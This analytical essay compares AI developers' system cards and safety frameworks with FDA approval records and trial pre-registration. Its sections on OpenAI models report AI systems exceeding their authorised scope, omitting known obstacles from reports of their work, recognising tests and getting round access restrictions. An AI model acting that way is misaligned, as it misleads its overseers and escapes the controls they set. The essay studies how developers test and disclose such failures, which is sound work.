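The Institute, which is partly funded by AI companies, published its assessment on 7 October, so it had tested the product before Luna reached free users. Its results show that one of the protections OpenAI was relying on had gaps, and that friend-like behaviour was already a problem in the product before the model's score for emotional reliance fell. They can't show how much harm the regressions did.

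OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these scores. It had introduced the under-18 tests only in August, in its *GPT-5.6* (2026), and could have quietly dropped them when the scores fell. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of its cards, has an entry for another Luna update on 29 October, so the version with these scores may have been in use for only about three weeks.

The August card contains a similar case. In simulated conversations with users in distress, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it was replacing. OpenAI said that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, and that it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI released the model after a worrying result from one kind of test and a reassuring one from real users. The August decision had better evidence behind it, because OpenAI was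 now counting bad answers, whereas in 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. Still, conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small online experiment could easily miss an increase in bad answers. Readers would need to know how many such conversations the experiments covered to judge how reassuring the result was.

### Why one model was cancelled and others were not

OpenAI has released other models with faults that sound much like the ones that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

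| Model | What got worse | What OpenAI published about the size of the problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Resistance to some jailbreaks | Test scores; part of the drop was a grading error | Released, with the rest to be investigated "for future updates" |
| GPT-5.6 | Staying within what the user intended | "absolute rates remain low" | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within authorised scope; accurate reports of its own actions | No scores | Cancelled |
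| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mentioning known obstacles when reporting its work | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Released |

GPT-5.6 is the most awkward comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, which is nearly the same fault as Astra's scope problem.

OpenAI could have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also set a higher standard, since OpenAI had reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI was also under more public pressure over its agents' conduct in September than in June. Any of these would explain the difference, but without scores for GPT-6.1 there is no way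 to choose among them.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation. In the summary of the card that Mowshowitz reviews, OpenAI says that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that simulate long agentic work, but more often left out known obstacles when it reported back. For example, a model might say that it had finished a report without mentioning that one of the files was missing. OpenAI apparently regards this as a kind of deception, since the card has a section called "Blocker Deception". The second test that GPT-6.1 failed was also about honest reporting.

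The most likely explanation is that OpenAI fixed the scope problem and thought the omissions were tolerable. It also had a partial remedy, extra instructions in Codex, which it said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* substantially reduce the omissions. But OpenAI also advertised frontier performance at a lower cost in the launch post, and it had already gone without the flagship it had planned for October. A second cancellation in two months would have hurt OpenAI considerably more than the first, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected the decision.

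GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. Equal scores could therefore hide worse behaviour in ordinary use, and Mowshowitz concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is "losing ground". Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. In one test in the October card for Sol and Luna, Sol got round an access restriction in 28% of cases and Luna in 15.9%, both less often than GPT-5.6. 华尔街见闻 explains that OpenAI found the models often justified this by reasoning that the environment was synthetic. Some of them mistook an ordinary restriction for a planted attack and ignored it.

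So greater test awareness is a reason to trust the alignment scores less, but not to adjust them in a particular direction. It is an unusual adverse finding because a developer can't fix it by repairing the behaviour that the test measures, and because it weakens the tests a developer would need to justify a delay. OpenAI could have responded by requiring a wider margin on the other tests before release, but nothing in the summary shows that it did.

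OpenAI did respond to a different finding, the drop in jailbreak resistance, by adjusting the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz thinks partly mitigated the problem. SecureBio's biology tests had also led to a repair before launch. At least two findings therefore affected this model's safeguards, but there is no public sign that either put the launch in doubt.

### What staff and outside testers have said

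People who took part in the testing can fill in some of what the cards omit, although each saw only part of the process.

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had compressed safety testing for the original GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The following April, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for tests that had once taken months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* includes a reply from Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That month METR also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have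 brought out more ability.

An employee on a testing team knows how many days the tests took but may not know whether an executive would have moved the launch date because of a bad result. An outside group like METR knows when it got access and what it was allowed to try, but usually knows nothing about the company's discussions afterwards. Heidecke was much better placed to know how OpenAI used the results, but he also had the most reason to defend the process. The accounts agree well enough to believe at least that testing time had shrunk, since Heidecke's reply defends the shorter schedule and doesn't deny it.

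A shorter test can be just as good as a longer one. A program that asks ten thousand questions overnight gives the same information as one that takes a month to ask them. But when OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users, the automated tests missed the problem, while people chatting with the model noticed it. Automation can't speed up human testing much, so human testing is likely to suffer most when the schedule gets shorter.

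Accounts from 2026 are more specific. SecureBio's dated account of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that its findings arrived in time for OpenAI to act on them. Mowshowitz's review of the card has a section headed "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)", so OpenAI also published at least some unfavorable findings from the British government's testers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that it twice asked for a delay. His position makes this better evidence than an anonymous remark to a newspaper. However, the requests alone don't show whether the committee's concerns changed a release, which depends on what OpenAI's leadership did next.

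### When it is reasonable to release a model with a known fault

A developer that refused to release any model with a regression would hardly ever release one. New models are better at some things and worse at others, and some of the apparent declines are noise. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests and flags any drop so large that chance would produce it only 2.5% of the time. Even if the new model is as good as the old one, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

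Luna's declines are too large and too numerous to be noise of this kind. But holding the update back would have left free users with GPT-5.6 Luna, which had its own faults. OpenAI reported that the new model made fewer factual errors on nearly every measure, including in medicine and law, and better resisted attackers who adapt their approach over several messages. On a test of medical questions for clinicians, Luna's score rose from 44.1 to 48.2, with a penalty for long answers. Many more people ask ChatGPT about their health than try to make it produce gore, so the update could easily have done more good than harm.

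A company that runs its own model can also withdraw a faulty release. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update within days, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights. If critics treat every disclosed fault as a scandal, developers will run fewer tests or publish fewer results.

This defence works best when the people at risk can read about it. A company that gives GPT-6.2 Astra access to its files can learn from the card that the model sometimes fails to mention obstacles, and can check its work accordingly. A 14-year-old on a free account will not read a 24-page safety report, so disclosure for Luna lets researchers and regulators complain but does almost nothing to protect the users whose scores fell the most.

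The benefits to adults don't settle the question for teenagers either, because OpenAI may not have had to make one decision for both. It already applied different settings to accounts it believed belonged to minors, and it was keeping the older models in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks. It could perhaps have kept known teenagers on GPT-5.6 Luna until the emotional reliance score recovered. There may be a good objection, such as the cost of running both models or the value to teenagers of the new model's better health answers, but readers can't weigh it unless OpenAI states it.

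To judge the release, a reader would mainly need the under-18 results with the classifier switched on, since that is the version teenagers use, and a count of the serious failures alongside the general remark about severity. It would also help to know how low the emotional reliance score would have had to fall for OpenAI to withhold the model from minors. OpenAI came close to stating such a threshold in its earlier card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where it wrote that if it had seen "more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories" of its deception tests, it would have investigated further and been more cautious in its assessment. But it attached no number to "substantial" and did not say it would have delayed the release.

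## Whether the standard was fixed before the result was known

If a developer leaves a word like "substantial" undefined, it can decide what the word means after seeing the scores. It may do this in good faith, since people who want to launch a product can usually think of a reason why a disappointing result matters less than they had expected. A decision rule written beforehand takes away that freedom, so it is stronger evidence than a reason given later.

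A pass is stronger evidence of safety if the developer chose the standard before testing. Suppose a developer could reasonably choose any of five standards for a new model. A safe model has a 90% chance of meeting each one and an unsafe model has a 30% chance, independently of the others. If the developer picks one standard before testing, a safe model is three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If it tests first and then adopts a standard the model met, a safe model almost always passes, but an unsafe one passes 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), so a safe model is only 1.2 times as likely to pass. In both cases the developer could truthfully write that the model met its standard. Real standards overlap, so choosing the standard afterwards would usually weaken the evidence less than this.

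### What happened when researchers had to commit in advance

Medical researchers now register many trials by filing a plan in a public database that includes the outcome that will count as success. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Null results were more common among the 25 published later.

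The study compares two periods, and nobody assigned trials to registration at random, so registration is only one possible explanation for the difference. Ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin did record whether each trial used a placebo and whether industry had co-sponsored it, since either could affect the results.

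Psychologists have a stricter format, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

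This comparison isn't randomised either. Researchers choose the format, and they may choose it for hypotheses they already doubt. Registered reports also both hold researchers to a plan and guarantee that failures get published. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could explain the gap. System cards can have both problems, but we can't use the 52-point gap to estimate how much harm comes from flexible standards alone.

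Registration doesn't stop people from changing the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found 58 that had misreported their outcomes. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives the counts for 67 trials, in which the researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, about five of each per trial.

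COMPare counted all outcomes alike, so these figures don't show how often a trial's main outcome changed. Leaving out a minor blood test is much less serious than replacing the measure of success. The project also had no comparison group of unregistered trials. But it could send the journals a correction letter about every misreported trial only because each trial had a dated plan to compare with the paper.

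### Revisions and the releases that followed

Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to a registered plan. Developers revise them often, and several revisions came shortly before the release of a model that the new text would cover.

| Date of revision | What changed | What followed | Days later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI dropped its "medium" limit on deployment | o3 and o4-mini | 1 | Looser for release, but a model could reach Critical hacking ability more easily |
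| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its level 3 security standard | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause | Mythos Preview, for staff | 0 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarified what counts as doubling AI progress | Mythos Preview, for partners | 5 | Ruled out an easier way to cross the threshold |
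| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefined CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons | Claude Fable 5 | 14 | Mixed |

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September revision came about two months before the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

A short gap between a policy revision and a release is weak evidence of a bad motive, because large developers release models often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to All Things How, nine days after Mythos Preview. If a company released a model every six weeks and revised its policy at random times, a third of the revisions would come within 14 days before a release. A long gap doesn't rule out a bad motive either, since developers see results from early checkpoints months before launch. To judge a revision, we have to check what changed and whether the next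 model needed the change to qualify for release.

### OpenAI's framework and the first Critical model

Under its first framework, OpenAI (2023) could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below. The 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI can now deploy a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

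This change was smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested. Fortune reported a move from ruling out anything above medium risk to considering high-risk models with precautions, but the 2023 rating already took safeguards into account. However, the old framework defined a scale for the remaining risk, while the new one leaves the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership to interpret "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new structure more sensible but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

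OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the next day. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was true of o3, the model didn't need the looser rule. By June 2025 the company was preparing for models with High biological capability, so it changed the rule before it had a model that depended on it, though it probably expected one.

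The same revision made another rule stricter by making the Critical level easier to reach. In 2023, one way for a model to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it could have argued under the 2023 wording that the model fell short, since nobody had shown that the model could exploit flaws in all software projects.

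OpenAI had fixed the threshold almost 16 months before Astra reached it, but had been much less definite about what it would do once a model got that far. Its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced stricter controls on 7 August, but said on 18 August that it needed an approach broader than the current framework. On 28 September, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

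The people who decided which safeguards were good enough already had a finished model waiting for release. OpenAI can reply that an expectation isn't a promise, and that it specified the new controls as soon as it needed them. But the written rule guaranteed only that OpenAI would do something about a Critical model, not how much it would do.

### What a rival's release can change

OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

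Announcing the change is better than relaxing a rule quietly, and anyone could check whether OpenAI had done so. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, one more release may add little risk, and every other developer can reason the same way. If they all adopted the clause, each would only have to be somewhat more careful than the least careful company with a comparable model.

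Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, probably the case that worries people most.

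Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, but says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must both approve the risk report. These are real checks on who approves the decision, but they don't specify which finding would stop a model.

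### Anthropic's moving thresholds

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance and approved by its board. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

At the same time, Anthropic disclosed where it had fallen short of the old policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tasks. The new version allowed six months between rounds, up from three. Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed work, which is plausible, but a company that found the deadline inconvenient would give the same reason.

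The change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic's level 3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Claude Opus 4 became the first model released under that standard. Anthropic argued that attackers seeking weapons were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may well be right, but Anthropic cited no new evidence in its change log and could have made the same argument the previous October.

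Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview. It was a complete rewrite, which takes far longer than a day, so the shared date proves little. The smaller revisions that followed are more informative, because Anthropic published both the problem and its solution.

One threshold in version 3.0 was AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Five days later, it reported that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

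In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It does not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays steady. METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 therefore can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed under the current text. Anthropic wrote this rule about four months before the estimate, so the rule was not a response to it. In November Anthropic also announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. The revised policy can apparently still have consequences.

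CB-2 is the closest parallel to a switched outcome. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, on "a very literal reading", this model and many others already gave such help by making these teams more productive. It instead judged the model by what it had intended the threshold to mean, said it would probably revise the wording, and revised it on 26 May.

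The current threshold requires more ability, since a model must be able to replace rare experts, but less potential damage, since weapons comparable to COVID-19 now count. Anthropic also noted in the card that its approach resembled the wording of an earlier policy, about helping junior biologists match a world-class state weapons team. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the stricter reading to suit Mythos Preview, though it did apply the new standard seven weeks before publishing it.

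### When the tests no longer settle the matter

A threshold fixed in advance is useful only while some models score above it and others below. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

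The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that only 11 of the 16 employees gave a strong signal at first. He also worried about groupthink and professional pressure. Employees know the model's weaknesses better than almost anyone, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

One of the older tests had given a contrary result. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an experimental setup of the model sped up one task 427-fold, when Anthropic's limit for that task was 100-fold. Anthropic used such limits to rule out a danger, so exceeding one meant that the test could no longer be used for reassurance, not that the model had crossed the larger threshold. Setting aside a failed test and asking staff instead looks a lot like switching outcomes, but Anthropic had already included a staff survey among its tests for the previous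 model, Opus 4.5, so it hadn't invented the method for this result.

A rule for interpreting the answers was missing, so readers can't tell whether eight doubtful colleagues out of 16 would have mattered when five did not. Follow-up questions need a rule too. If a company follows up only with people whose answers were awkward, it will correct mistakes in only one direction. It could avoid both problems by choosing the respondents, the wording and the number of doubtful answers that would matter before anyone had used the model, and by asking everyone the same follow-up questions.

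Anthropic partly avoided this problem by promising, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, while admitting that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It is much easier to agree on whether a model is clearly more capable than the last one than on whether it could replace a researcher, so less depended on the survey. But the promise only required a report, which doesn't prevent a model's release.

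The difficulty was greater two months later. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called the reports it gathered from staff "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", and it had few concrete tests left that the model hadn't mastered.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A high score prompts a closer look but doesn't settle the question, because the Safety Advisory Group then makes a holistic judgment. OpenAI could publish the thresholds before testing each model, so that readers would know when the group had departed from them and could ask why.

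### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Developers have a good case for changing their standards. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before they had models with most of the abilities the frameworks cover. A company that kept a useless test because it had promised to would make worse decisions. If it could never correct a threshold, it would also have reason to write vague ones. Doctors running a trial may also change their plan if they learn that a measurement doesn't work.

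A revision deserves more trust if the developer would have had the same reason to make it whatever the next model scored. Earlier documents can help show this, as the older weapons wording did for CB-2. New evidence is even better if the developer names and dates it. Neither supports the insider exclusion, so its timing matters more.

Whether a change made the standard stricter or looser also matters. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking became easier for a model to reach in 2025, and this later led to delays and extra monitoring for the company. A developer that only loosened rules its next model was about to fail would be much harder to believe. But a stricter rule has little effect on a company if no model is near the threshold, and a company could tighten several such rules to make up for loosening the one that mattered.

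When a developer changes a standard while a model is awaiting release, the most useful check is to judge the model by both versions and publish both results. Readers can then see whether the change affected the release and, if so, what it allowed. Anthropic came close to doing this when it admitted how Mythos Preview fared on a literal reading of CB-2. It did not do the equivalent for the security standard it changed before Opus 4, which would have shown whether the company could have met the earlier version.

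Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for some of its research goals. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, at least as many ways around its weapons filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadline and records that the goal was completed on 6 October. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and missing it would not have stopped a release. But an outsider can compare the goal with the result, and Anthropic could record a release threshold in the same format.

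## Drug approval: files that record reasons, dissent and refusals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and its staff document each decision in a file of dated and signed papers. Many of these files are public, so researchers have compared them with what companies told doctors and investors about the drugs. Outsiders can seldom do this for an AI model, because the developer usually writes the only detailed account of the release.

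### What the file contains

A company applying for approval sends the FDA its trial results, including those from trials that failed. Groups of specialists then write separate reviews of the application. For eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, they included neurology reviewers, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists. Because the reviews are separate, a statistician who finds the evidence weak can record that without first persuading the medical reviewers.

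The reviewers summarise the case for and against the drug in a table called the benefit-risk framework. Its rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column gives the evidence and its uncertainties, and the other gives the conclusions and the reasons for them. The official responsible for the decision then signs a memo explaining it, and the FDA sends the company either an approval letter or a complete response letter. According to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters* database, a complete response letter means that the agency won't approve the application in its current form, and it describes the specific deficiencies. The company can fix them and apply again, much as OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and followed it with GPT-6.2.

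Since 2007, federal law has required the FDA to publish the file when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient. The file must include a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it.

Most doctors and patients see only the label, the official instructions for using the drug. According to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, the label's section on clinical trials is typically a few paragraphs long, while the medical review's discussion of effectiveness usually runs to tens of pages. The company drafts the label, but the FDA has to agree to the wording. The company writes its press releases alone, mostly for investors. Like a label, a system card describes a product's limits for customers, but nobody outside the developer has to approve the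 text.

The public files have gaps too. When Kirsch and colleagues requested the files on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the FDA's documents left out the average changes in patients' scores for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

### What companies left out

In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. A company must tell the FDA about a trial beforehand if it plans to use the trial in an application, so it can't hide the trial from the agency when the result is bad.

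Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, and 11 of the 14 that did appear gave the impression of a positive result, according to the review article *Reporting bias in medical research*. In the journals, therefore, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. The average effect of the drugs was 32% larger in the articles than in the FDA's files.

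The drugs beat placebo on the FDA's figures, so the journals exaggerated a real but modest benefit. The comparison also can't show whether bad results went unpublished because companies never submitted them or because editors rejected them. But some of the distortion was in the articles themselves. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, and reports that ten negative trials were published as positive. Their authors had dropped unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one, and nobody could have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

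*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had 30 trials, 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. They reported seven of the 15 negative trials accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six other negative trials were never published. The remaining two appeared only in a combined analysis, which reached a positive result by using a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. In the journals, 17 of 24 trials therefore appeared positive, or 71%. The articles overstated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs.

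The drug vilazodone has the largest remaining gap between articles and files. Both of its positive trials appeared in journals, but none of its five negative ones did. The overall gap disappears if one counts only the doses that the FDA unambiguously approved, but this restriction excludes many of the failures, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

It isn't certain why reporting improved. Trial registration became compulsory in these years, but antidepressant makers were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden results. Turner and colleagues think reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

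*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), by Peter Lurie and other FDA staff, is more relevant to system cards than Turner's two studies because it is about the reasons for a decision rather than test results. It compared 61 complete response letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' announcements. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and for another 21% they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The letters contained 687 reasons for withholding approval, and the companies disclosed 93 of them, or 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

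This count treats all reasons as equally important, which makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, since an investor can do without a minor query about manufacturing. But companies also left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* gives the most serious examples. The FDA asked for a new trial in 32 letters, and companies disclosed only 59% of these requests. The FDA mentioned a higher death rate among patients taking the drug in seven letters, and only one company announced it.

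Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA refused to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons. Like Lurie's team, they worked for the FDA and used letters that outsiders couldn't see, so nobody else could check at the time how they had matched the letters to companies' disclosures.

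This does not prove that system cards are equally selective. AI developers may be more candid, and OpenAI did publish the scores that fell in GPT-6 Luna. But people who had only the drug companies' own documents could not see what was missing, and most readers of a system card likewise have only the developer's account.

### Eteplirsen and a decision against the reviewers' advice

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them before they reach 40. Patients produce little or no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein. It applied for FDA approval in June 2015, when there was no approved treatment for the disease.

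The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and then study the drug further. For eteplirsen, the surrogate was dystrophin. A 2013 article about Sarepta's 12-patient trial reported dramatic increases, but a more reliable measurement after 180 weeks showed an average rise of 0.93% of the normal level.

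The FDA's reviewers thought this was too little. On 25 April 2016, its outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre and had the authority to decide, favoured approval. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) sets out Woodcock's reasoning and the objections to it. She argued that regulators worry a great deal about approving a drug that doesn't work and too little about rejecting one that does, and that when a disease is devastating, patients suffer from the second mistake.

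On 3 June, Woodcock wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving new data, if they showed "a meaningful increase in dystrophin". She set this decision rule before seeing the result, but did not define "meaningful". The data arrived on 27 June and showed an increase of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. Woodcock later said the FDA had missed the four-day target because the results were disappointing. On 6 July she told the reviewers she still intended to approve the drug.

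Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, filed a 27-page appeal on 18 July. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, he wrote that five FDA offices agreed that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose it studied. The appeal went to a board chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, which was to check whether the drug centre had considered all the evidence and given Unger a proper chance to object, not whether Woodcock was right. Borio found that the centre had done both, but her board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to arrange a review of the science too.

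Califf deferred to Woodcock. BioPharma Dive quotes his view that the decision was "a matter of reasoned expert opinion and judgment" and that he should overrule her only if the available data couldn't support her. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September.

The file is a decision record because it names the person who decided, gives her reasons, and includes the main alternative, which was to refuse approval. The reviewers' briefing memorandum, dated 9 April, and Unger's and Borio's documents all predate the approval. The file also contains details that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. Woodcock admitted to Borio's board that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014. One reviewer, who asked to remain anonymous, said the team was never sure "whether they were discussing science, policies, or politics".

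But the record doesn't show that the evidence could have changed the outcome. Woodcock held her view despite the reviewers' objections, the committee's vote and the disappointing data, which delayed the approval by about 12 weeks. Data showing no increase at all might have stopped her. She could also have been right to discount a weak result, if wrongly rejecting the drug would have been harmful enough. European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018 on much the same small trials, so regulators can disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. A good record lets readers see and judge that disagreement, but it can't make the decision depend on the findings.

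The FDA overrode its advisers again in June 2021, when it approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It had asked 11 outside experts whether one successful trial could be the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second had failed. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA then granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It had not asked the advisers about approving it on that basis. The published file includes a review by an FDA statistician who opposed approval, so readers can see both the dissent and the change of standard.

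### Publishing refusals

For a long time, the FDA was open only about the drugs it approved. Herder (2018) pointed out in *Reviving the FDA's Authority* that the agency kept its reasons for rejecting a drug confidential. Like a collection of system cards, the public files therefore lacked the reasons for refusals.

European law requires the European Medicines Agency to publish its reasons for refusing a drug. At the time of Lurie's study, Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasted this with the FDA's confidentiality. The European agency also publishes its assessments of withdrawn applications, which matters because a company that expects a refusal can usually avoid one by withdrawing. In Canada, companies withdrew 14 submissions for new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022, while only two submissions ended in a formal notice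 of non-compliance, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. A list of formal refusals would therefore have missed most of the drugs that failed. The Canadian regulator generally published few or no details about what was wrong with the data.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters, but the agency didn't act on the proposal. Industry objected that the letters contained confidential business information. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner who had supported the idea, said the real obstacle was the staff time needed to remove that information.

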